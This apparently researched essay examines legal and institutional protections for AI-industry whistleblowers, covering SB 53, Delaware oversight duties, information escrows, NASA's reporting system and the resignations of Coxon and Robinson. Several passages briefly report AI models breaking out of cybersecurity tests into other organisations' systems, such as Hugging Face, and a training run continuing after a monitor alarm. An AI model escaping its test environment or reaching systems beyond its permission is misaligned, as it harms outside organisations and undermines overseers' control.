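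Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press), criticized the late changes to the law for narrowing who qualifies. The article reports that these concessions limited coverage to selected safety staff and protected them only in cases involving serious harm or extreme risk.

This criticism is fair for dangers that break no law. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice such a danger, but SB 53 gives that engineer no clear right to report it. "Illusion" is too strong, however, because the engineer can still report a broken safety framework or a misleading statement under the older California law. The narrow definition may have some benefit, because safety staff are more likely to judge a technical risk correctly and less likely to accuse colleagues by mistake. But a reasonable-belief test already filters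 out baseless claims without excluding everyone in other jobs.

### What directors must do with warnings

Whistleblower laws protect people who report concerns. A separate line of court decisions in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, covers what directors must do to hear about those concerns. It began in 1996 with a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid heavy penalties over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a system for bringing important information to them.

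In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court described two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it or the clear warnings, known as red flags, that it produces. Either failure must amount to bad faith. Directors who tried to oversee the company but did it badly are not liable, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

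*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company sometimes have a chance. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to pass such reports on. The court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, so directors couldn't leave it entirely to management. In 2023 a Delaware court held that executives also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags to the board.

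OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, so their directors have this duty. xAI began as a Nevada company, and Delaware court decisions do not govern Nevada companies. A shareholder could argue that model safety is as essential to OpenAI as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The argument is strongest where the law sets a safety rule, because Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking business risks. Courts might treat a reckless but lawful release as only a business risk.

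SB 53 makes a company's published safety framework legally binding and requires that directors get quarterly updates on employees' reports. A director who receives a credible report of a violation and does nothing can't later claim not to have known about it.

The duty still gives employees little direct help, and a dismissed whistleblower has no claim under it. Normally only shareholders can sue over a breach, usually on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The duty mainly gives directors a personal reason to ask how bad news reaches them and to record the answer.

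### Federal, New York and European rules in December 2026

No federal law specifically protects AI workers. On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and cosponsors from both parties introduced a bill that would, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on that bill in early December, so employees could not yet rely on these protections.

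The bill would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a recent example, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would have applied only if the employee had reason to expect a catastrophe, while the federal bill would have required only a substantial and specific danger.

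Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found a serious weakness in the bill's wording. The bill also requires that the employer failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. A company that held one meeting about the problem could argue that it responded, and the employee would then have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. The bill would award employees twice their lost pay but doesn't explicitly mention equity, which may be half of an AI engineer's income. Both publications come from people connected with AIWI, which campaigns for the bill, but anyone can check these objections against its text.

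Congress could also weaken the existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, the bill could suspend the safety duties whose violation California employees can now report.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Its main effect for whistleblowers is to create new violations they can report. An older law, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, protects them, and it already covers illegal conduct and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough.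 Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, lists section 740 among the laws under which people fired for raising AI risks may sue.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. Ganz and Koch note that companies must acknowledge a report within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months. Since August 2026, the directive has also protected people who report violations of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for them. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive protects job applicants, shareholders and board members as well as staff. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But like most whistleblower laws, it mainly covers breaches of law.

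### A chief executive who misleads the board

Suppose a chief executive tells the directors that a new model has passed an internal review, when nobody has reviewed it. The review was voluntary, the company's published framework doesn't mention it, and the model poses no unusual danger. An employee tells an independent director the truth and loses their job. The employee would probably have little legal protection:

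| Source of protection | Would it cover this report? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Probably, but the employee might not be able to enforce it in court |
| California's section 1102.5 | Only with reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law |
| SB 53 | Only with reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act |
| New York's section 740 | Only with a reasonable belief that there was illegal conduct or a danger to the public |
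| The proposed federal bill | No, without a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger |
| The EU directive | No, without a possible breach of EU law |
| Delaware's oversight duty | No, because it binds directors and executives and gives the employee no claim |

The answer would change if the published framework required the review, because skipping it would then violate SB 53. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, so the employee could report the company if it repeated such a claim to the public. The ban isn't expressly limited to public statements, so a lawyer might argue that misleading the directors is enough. But it covers only statements by the developer, and a court could treat a chief executive's briefing to the board as an internal communication instead.

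Lying to directors may also breach a chief executive's fiduciary duty, the obligation to act loyally in the company's interests. According to OpenAI's policy, the California attorney general's hotline accepts reports about breaches of fiduciary responsibility. But an employee who makes such a report may not be protected, because section 1102.5 covers reports of broken statutes, rules and regulations. Luskin notes that California courts also let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. However, the employee would normally have to show that the policy comes from a statute or regulation too.

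Oddly, these rules protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that the chief executive's lie was illegal, but not a better-informed colleague who realizes that it was legal.

Legal protection can also depend on who receives the report. For reports inside the company, California's laws protect people who go to someone with authority over them, or to a fellow employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An independent director isn't an employee and usually exercises authority only as part of the board, so a company might argue that a private conversation with one director isn't protected. Employees who go to directors may need that protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about security.

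Much of what OpenAI's executives told the directors in 2023 probably falls into this gap. It is rarely illegal to tell two colleagues contradictory things or to leave a product launch out of a briefing, but a board needs to know about both to judge whether it can trust its chief executive. A law that protected every such report would also protect some that were mistaken, and could make it harder to dismiss a person who used the board to pursue a feud. Requiring a reasonable belief and protecting only reports made to directors would reduce these problems, because the accusation would stay private while the board checked it. Even without such a law, a company could write the same protection into its employment contracts, and a dismissed employee could ask a court to enforce it.

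## Anonymous reports, escrows and neutral third parties

Several people often have evidence about the same leader, but whoever speaks first takes most of the risk, because they have only their own word against a powerful person's denial. The next accuser can point to the first one's account for support. When everyone waits for someone else to go first, economists call it the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that crowd at the edge of the ice because none wants to be first into water that may hide a killer whale.

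*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives two reasons why people would rather not be the first to complain. Retaliation is less likely to fall on one person when several have complained. People are also often unsure whether what they saw was wrong. A researcher who gets a false account of a safety test from the chief executive may assume it was an honest mistake until a colleague describes getting a different false account.

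### How an escrow works

Ayres and Unkovic proposed information escrows mainly for reporting sexual harassment at universities, though they thought escrows could also help corporate whistleblowers. The escrow holds each accusation until enough people have accused the same person.

Suppose an engineer, a lawyer and a product manager at an AI company have each seen the chief executive mislead colleagues about safety tests, and none of them knows about the others. The escrow holds reports until two of them name the same person. In January the engineer deposits a signed account, which the escrow dates and keeps confidential. In April the lawyer deposits an account of a different incident. The escrow confirms that both name the same person and sends them to the independent directors together, so neither employee has to go first. The product manager never used the escrow, but learns of the resulting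 inquiry and comes forward too.

Whether the directors hear more this way depends on how many extra people the escrow persuades to write something down. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the three decide independently, and that anyone who would have spoken alone uses the escrow instead:

| Arrangement | Chance that each employee reports | Chance that the directors hear anything |
|---|---|---|
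| No escrow | 10% | 27% |
| Escrow, threshold of two | 40% | 35% |
| Escrow, threshold of two | 30% | 22% |
| Escrow, threshold of three | 40% | 6% |

In the second row, there is also a 43 percent chance that exactly one employee makes a deposit, in which case the escrow holds a true report that no director will see.

Ayres and Unkovic ran a more detailed simulation of professors who harass up to four students. They assumed that 10 percent of victims would complain alone, and that an escrow would attract 5 percent of those victims and 15 percent of the victims who would otherwise stay silent. With a threshold of two, a harasser's chance of being investigated rose from 27.3 to 31.2 percent. About 74 percent of deposits went unmatched at that threshold, and 97.1 percent did at a threshold of three. Harassers with a single victim were slightly less likely to be investigated, because a few of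 their victims used the escrow instead of complaining directly.

The simulated gain disappeared when Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 30 percent of the people willing to complain alone would switch to the escrow, and also when they assumed that 70 percent of victims would complain anyway. They chose their starting numbers by informally asking professors and students, and they left out false accusations, so the simulation is not a forecast. But it suggests that an escrow is most useful where nearly everyone stays silent, and that people who use one should remain free to complain directly, as Ayres and Unkovic recommend.

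An escrow can also improve the evidence. Depositors can't copy an account they don't know exists, so if two accounts resemble each other, the directors can treat them as nearly independent. This advantage disappears if the depositors have already talked. At OpenAI in 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati could have triggered an escrow that released reports once two people had filed them, although much of what Sutskever knew about Sam Altman came from Murati. An escrow should therefore ask depositors for their sources.

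### What Callisto's figures show

Callisto, a US nonprofit, has offered an escrow for sexual assault reports since 2015. Students could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to their university, or enter the attacker's identity into a matching system. In the last case, the university learned of the report only if another student named the same person.

Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* says that about 9 percent of undergraduates with access had visited its websites. That year, users entered 30.1 percent of completed records into matching and sent 13.7 percent to their university. Of the records in matching, 15 percent matched that year, compared with 10 percent since 2015. Such percentages can represent few records. The New York Health Foundation, which funded Callisto's work, counted 280 records at participating campuses in one academic year, of which 87 went into matching.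 If 15 percent of those matched, that would be about 13 records.

The figures show that some people will use an escrow and that it can find repeat accusations, but not what investigators concluded about the people accused. Callisto also reported that victims who visited its website were six times more likely to report an assault than those who didn't, but people who visit the site are probably already thinking about reporting.

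Callisto has since changed the design. Its current service, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone with a US university email address and sends nothing to universities. Users identify the attacker by a phone number, email address or social media account. When two users enter the same identifier, Callisto notifies them separately and offers a confidential adviser. The users decide what to do next. In a two-year pilot, 15 percent of entries matched, and some matches were between people at universities on opposite coasts.

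An escrow that covers many institutions would suit AI, where leaders and staff often move between companies. A former employee of a founder's first company could match with someone at the founder's second company if both named the founder. But under Callisto's current rules, only the accusers learn of a match, so the directors wouldn't know unless an accuser told them.

### Hiding a report among routine checks

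A director can also protect an employee by making it hard to tell whether anyone has made a report. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) used game theory to study a situation in which someone can threaten a potential whistleblower. They found that a recipient whose actions depend too closely on reports stops receiving them.

Suppose a finance chief is falsifying accounts, only one accountant could reveal it, and the finance chief has threatened to dismiss the accountant if auditors ever arrive. The board has promised to send auditors after every report and sends them at no other time, so a report would bring auditors, and their arrival would prove that the accountant spoke. The accountant therefore stays silent, and the finance chief never has to carry out the threat.

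Now suppose the board also sends auditors at random. The finance chief thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the accountant will report in a given year, and knows that the board always checks after a report. If the board also checks in 25 percent of the years without a report, then when auditors arrive, the chance that the accountant spoke is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

| Chance of a check when nobody has reported | Chance that the accountant spoke, if auditors arrive |
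|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |

Carrying out the threat would now also hurt the finance chief, who would have to dismiss a silent accountant in one year out of four, losing a useful employee and perhaps provoking the complaint the threat was meant to prevent. If the finance chief lets a check pass without dismissing anyone, the accountant learns that the threat was a bluff.

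Much of the burden of random checks falls on honest people. If a board oversees 40 department heads, 38 of them honest, and randomly inspects 25 percent each year, it would inspect nine or ten honest ones a year. The checks take up their time and may cast some suspicion on them, though less than if checks followed only accusations. A board could instead make it harder to tell whether someone had filed a report by ignoring some reports, but it would then fail to act on some misconduct it had heard about.

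The random checks must also look like those prompted by a report. If the auditors go straight to an invoice that only the accountant handled, the finance chief will know who spoke. If OpenAI's directors had talked to a few randomly chosen employees every quarter, they could have questioned witnesses in 2023 without attracting much attention.

### Small teams, urgent news and false matches

Leaving a name off a report does little to protect someone on a small team, because the details can reveal who wrote it. Ayres and Unkovic's escrow design doesn't guarantee anonymity after a match either, because the escrow then files a complaint on behalf of the depositors.

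Anonymous claims are also hard to investigate, because a director can't question the author. A two-way anonymous inbox helps if the author keeps checking it. A third party that knows who the author is can do more, because it can relay questions and answers and judge whether the author was in a position to know. But a court might order the third party to hand over its records. Callisto reduces that risk by encrypting its data so that its own engineers can't read it.

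A threshold can delay urgent reports. If the chief executive in the example had released an untested model in February, the engineer's January report would have reached the directors two months too late. An escrow could let depositors set a date after which it sends a lone report anyway, or ask them at the start whether anyone is in immediate danger.

Thresholds also protect an innocent person much less well when many people know that person. Suppose each employee has a 1 percent chance of making a false accusation, independently of the others. A manager with 20 staff has an 18 percent chance of facing at least one false accusation, but only a 1.7 percent chance of facing at least two. The chief executive of a company with 700 employees has a more than 99 percent chance of facing at least two. A match against a famous leader may therefore be very weak evidence until somebody reads and compares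 the accounts. Two people who agree to lie can also defeat a threshold of two at a company of any size.

Relying on the number of accusations may also change who makes them. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who faces severe punishment if convicted. That person has reason to avoid wronging a second victim, whose report could support the first victim's, so a real victim may expect to be the only accuser and stay silent. Potential accusers also want to report when they think others will, which makes their reports depend less on what happened to them. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common.

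*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reached a similar result for cases in which the authorities add up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offense. A board does much the same when it judges a pattern of alleged dishonesty. Real leaders may not calculate so carefully, but one of the proposed remedies, a milder punishment, is easy to apply to an escrow. A match should start an inquiry rather than lead straight to dismissal.

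### What pilots tell NASA

The most heavily used neutral third party in this field deals with mistakes in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

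The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to hear about such near misses, but it also punished pilots who broke its rules. NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) recounts that the FAA soon realized this would discourage pilots from reporting. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

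Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew give their names when they report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so the system is confidential but not anonymous. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name and the date, which the reporter can use as proof of having reported. It later destroys the original. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it.

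In return, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

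Neither the confidentiality nor the immunity covers accidents and crimes. NASA forwards reports of these, with names, to the responsible agencies.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million in total and sent out more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the system's database, which researchers and the public can search.

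NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. Between 2007 and 2016 it sent 2,100 alerts and received 887 replies (Connell 2017, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). In about a third of the replies, the recipient had acted or begun to act because of the alert, and in 21 percent the recipient disputed the facts. The number of reports is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

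### When the problem is a leader's honesty

Connell, who directed NASA's program, said it is not for whistleblowing or enforcement. NASA removes the names of companies as well as people from the reports. Pilots can learn to avoid misreading a chart without knowing which crew misread it, but a director can't act on a report that a chief executive misled a board unless the report identifies them.

The immunity would not transfer well either. It encourages people to admit their own honest mistakes, which does not help when a leader deceives the board on purpose. An employee who reports the leader usually fears the employer, not a regulator's fine, so a regulator's promise not to punish would not address that fear. The employee would also be easier to identify than a pilot, because thousands of crews use the same airports but only a handful of people may know what a chief executive told the directors.

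NASA doesn't let the analysts who read its incident reports keep jobs with the FAA or the airlines, and most of them have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, so they are independent and understand the reports. A similar body for AI could collect reports of tests that teams skipped under deadline pressure, or of models that gained access to systems they should not have. Companies could encourage such reports by promising not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report promptly.

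This could also occasionally expose a leader's dishonesty. If a chief executive told the board that every model had passed its tests, but a neutral body had received 15 reports of skipped tests at that company, the directors would want to know why the accounts differed. The body would have to name the company to the directors, which goes beyond what NASA does, but it would not need to name or accuse any individual.

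### What AI staff can use in 2026

AIWI's Third Opinion service helps insiders before they decide whether to report. An insider can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The service addresses the second reason for waiting that Ayres and Unkovic gave, because an expert can say whether a test result would worry other people in the field. But an expert who can't see the confidential details may be able to give only a general answer.

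AIWI also directs insiders to lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for whistleblowers' defense. Ganz and Koch describe these services but don't say how many people use them, although they recommend that agencies publish how many cases they receive, how the cases end and how long they take.

The European Union has gone further by giving insiders an official recipient. At the end of November 2025, its AI Office opened a channel for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models and certain other systems. Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Whistleblowers can send documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public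 can complain about an AI provider through a separate form, which requires their name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

The channel opened before its users had legal protection and before the AI Office had enforcement powers. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that the protection would start only in August 2026, so people who reported in the first eight months risked retaliation. The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

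Such requests could protect a whistleblower in the way Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result suggests. If the AI Office regularly sends the same questions to several companies, a company that receives them can't conclude that one of its employees has talked. But following up on the answers takes staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36. The Commission's description of the whistleblower channel gives no figures on reports received.

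The EU channel is for reporting violations of the AI Act, so it would probably not help the three employees in the escrow example unless the chief executive's false statements also concealed a violation. Neither AIWI nor the Commission describes a service that would hold one employee's account until a colleague deposited another. For now, each of the three would have to approach the directors alone or find the others by asking around, which could alert the chief executive.

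## When private warnings fail and people go public

An employee whose internal warning has had no effect can give up, resign or tell the public. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed a similar choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who depend on an organization that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often don't learn what. A complaint can explain the problem, but managers can ignore it.

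Hirschman argued that complaints work better when managers believe the person might leave. The option to go public can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that a team skipped a safety test, and fixing this would cost $2 million. If the manager expects the engineer to stay and keep quiet, ignoring the warning saves the company $2 million. But if the manager sees a 20 percent chance that an ignored engineer will resign and publish, which would cost $20 million in lost business and $500,000 to replace the engineer, ignoring the warning has an expected cost of $4.1 million, so fixing the problem is cheaper. The engineer doesn't have to make a threat, and an explicit one might look like blackmail.

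Being able to publish gives the engineer this influence only if fixing the problem would cost the company less than the publicity and would make publication less likely. If the fix were to delay a major model at a cost of $200 million, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile for the company in this example, even if publicity were otherwise guaranteed.

Leaving can also hurt those who stay. Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality may be the first to go, which deprives the organization of its best critics. When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, its directors lost two senior people who might later have confirmed or disputed complaints about Sam Altman. The threat to leave can work against critics too, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's staff used it to get Altman back.

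### Two warnings about Facebook

Arturo Béjar had led work on user safety at Facebook and later returned as a consultant to Instagram, which Facebook owns. On October 5, 2021, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other senior executives about harm to teenagers. He drew on a large survey of Instagram users, in which 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the previous week. Béjar has said that Zuckerberg never replied. Other executives responded, but he saw little change, and in November 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

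Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, answered that such surveys measure something different from its own figures on how much content breaks its rules. That is true, but the survey is still worrying. If one post in 1,000 is abusive and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one abusive post that week is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A company could truthfully report that 99.9 percent of what people see is harmless while most of its users encounter abuse every week.

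Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, instead copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before leaving in May 2021, and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and the SEC. She testified to the Senate on the day Béjar sent his email. By then Facebook had paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, two weeks after the newspaper began publishing stories based on the documents. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta.

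Haugen's route changed far more, and faster, but it also led Facebook to restrict what its employees could see. Many of the documents she copied had been open to employees in unrelated jobs. In October 2021, Facebook made some of its internal discussion groups about safety private to limit leaks, so employees outside those groups could no longer come across the kind of research that had alarmed her.

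Béjar's email achieved little at the time but became useful two years later. Because he had warned executives privately first, he could tell senators both what the survey had found and who had known. Executives can deny having seen a leaked study more easily than an email addressed to them.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signatories, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement at the risk of losing his equity. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) connects the letter to the controversy over those agreements a few weeks earlier. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were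 insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which companies and lawmakers have met only in part:

| Request | What has changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for it | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their routine non-disparagement terms | OpenAI's release left out mutual agreements, and outsiders know little about other companies |
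| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires an anonymous internal channel at large frontier developers, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports | No single process reaches all three, and former staff often fall outside company policies |
| A culture that lets staff raise concerns about risks openly, including in public, while protecting trade secrets | Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 2026 | They depend largely on their employers' tolerance |
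| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | EU law protects some public disclosures | US law offers private employees little or no such protection |

Companies have the strongest reason to resist the fourth request, because it would let employees decide when other routes have failed. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. The federal bill they support would protect reports to the government or inside the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. This is a reasonable compromise if officials act on the reports they receive. If they don't, an employee with confidential evidence of a danger would be no freer to publish it than before.

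### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

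Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He was therefore mostly making public what other people had said in private. Neither AP's report, carried in ABC11's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), nor his interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) mentions a complaint to managers or directors before he left, so it is unclear whether he made one. Jan Leike followed the more familiar order at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), Leike said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before he resigned in 2024 and criticized them in public.

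Coxon's specific claims about Anthropic were mild. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quotes a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI. Since he gave up his Anthropic equity, he was probably not trying to raise the company's value, but that doesn't show that his beliefs were correct.

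Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that another researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

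Their support is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about AI's dangers, so it probably attracts people who already worry about them. Colleagues who discuss the same arguments every day also don't reach their conclusions independently.

Anthropic made no immediate comment. A spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to pace their development, and the next day he told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that the two agreed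 only about the danger. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman later endorsed Amodei's plan.

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said he would pursue a bill to pause advanced AI development. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

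It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders was already working on his bill, according to paddo, and the AI employees' joint statement on slowing development had come out in July. Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Amodei discussed those incidents in his essay, which he may well have been preparing before September 8. Coxon probably made it easier for politicians and executives to act on concerns they already had.

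### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He announced his departure in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

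Robinson's main example was that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI strengthened its security afterwards, but he wrote that the defenses soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of the essay. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

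In that summary, Robinson says he looked outside the company because staff were so busy sprinting from launch to launch that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, so the pressure had to come from elsewhere. The summary doesn't describe any proposal of his that managers rejected. But he wrote the framework, which gave him unusually good opportunities to argue for changes, so his conclusion that internal pressure wasn't enough deserves more weight than a newcomer's would. As recently as September 10 he was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, which suggests either that he decided quickly to leave or that he wanted the work to continue without him.

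OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models, Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Better monitoring would address part of Robinson's complaint, but not his objection to learning from failures after they happen.

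That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new Astra model because it failed the company's own safety tests. Constantin's report on the essay mentions the decision, so it can't have been a response to the public reaction. The decision counts somewhat against Robinson, since it shows that a failed test could stop a launch. But he also worried about accidents during training and testing, which canceling a launch doesn't prevent.

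Some readers praised Robinson for treating safety as a practical subject with established methods. Others joked that AI employees discover their consciences once they have made enough money, and wanted everyone who resigns on principle to disclose their shares, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would help readers judge a writer's motives, but it matters less for a claim such as the two-and-a-half-hour delay, because OpenAI's records would show whether it happened.

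### Warnings about AI and warnings about a company

Coxon's best-known claim was about a technology, and Robinson's was about the way one company works. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of claim when both come from people who have just resigned, but they call for different evidence:

| Claim | What it concerns | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | AI in general | Arguments and forecasts, with no decisive check in advance |
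| Executives express more fear in private than to the press | Several companies, with no executive named | Confidential interviews with staff |
| Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence | A named company | The company's research plans, if experts could read them |
| OpenAI let a training run continue for two and a half hours after an alarm | A named company's conduct | System logs and the people on duty |

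Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings from Anthropic's staff vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that lawmakers should still hear them. Both judgements are fair. A legislator can reasonably respond to widespread fear among experts by funding research or requiring outside tests. But a forecast about AI isn't enough for a board to dismiss a chief executive or for a regulator to fine a company.

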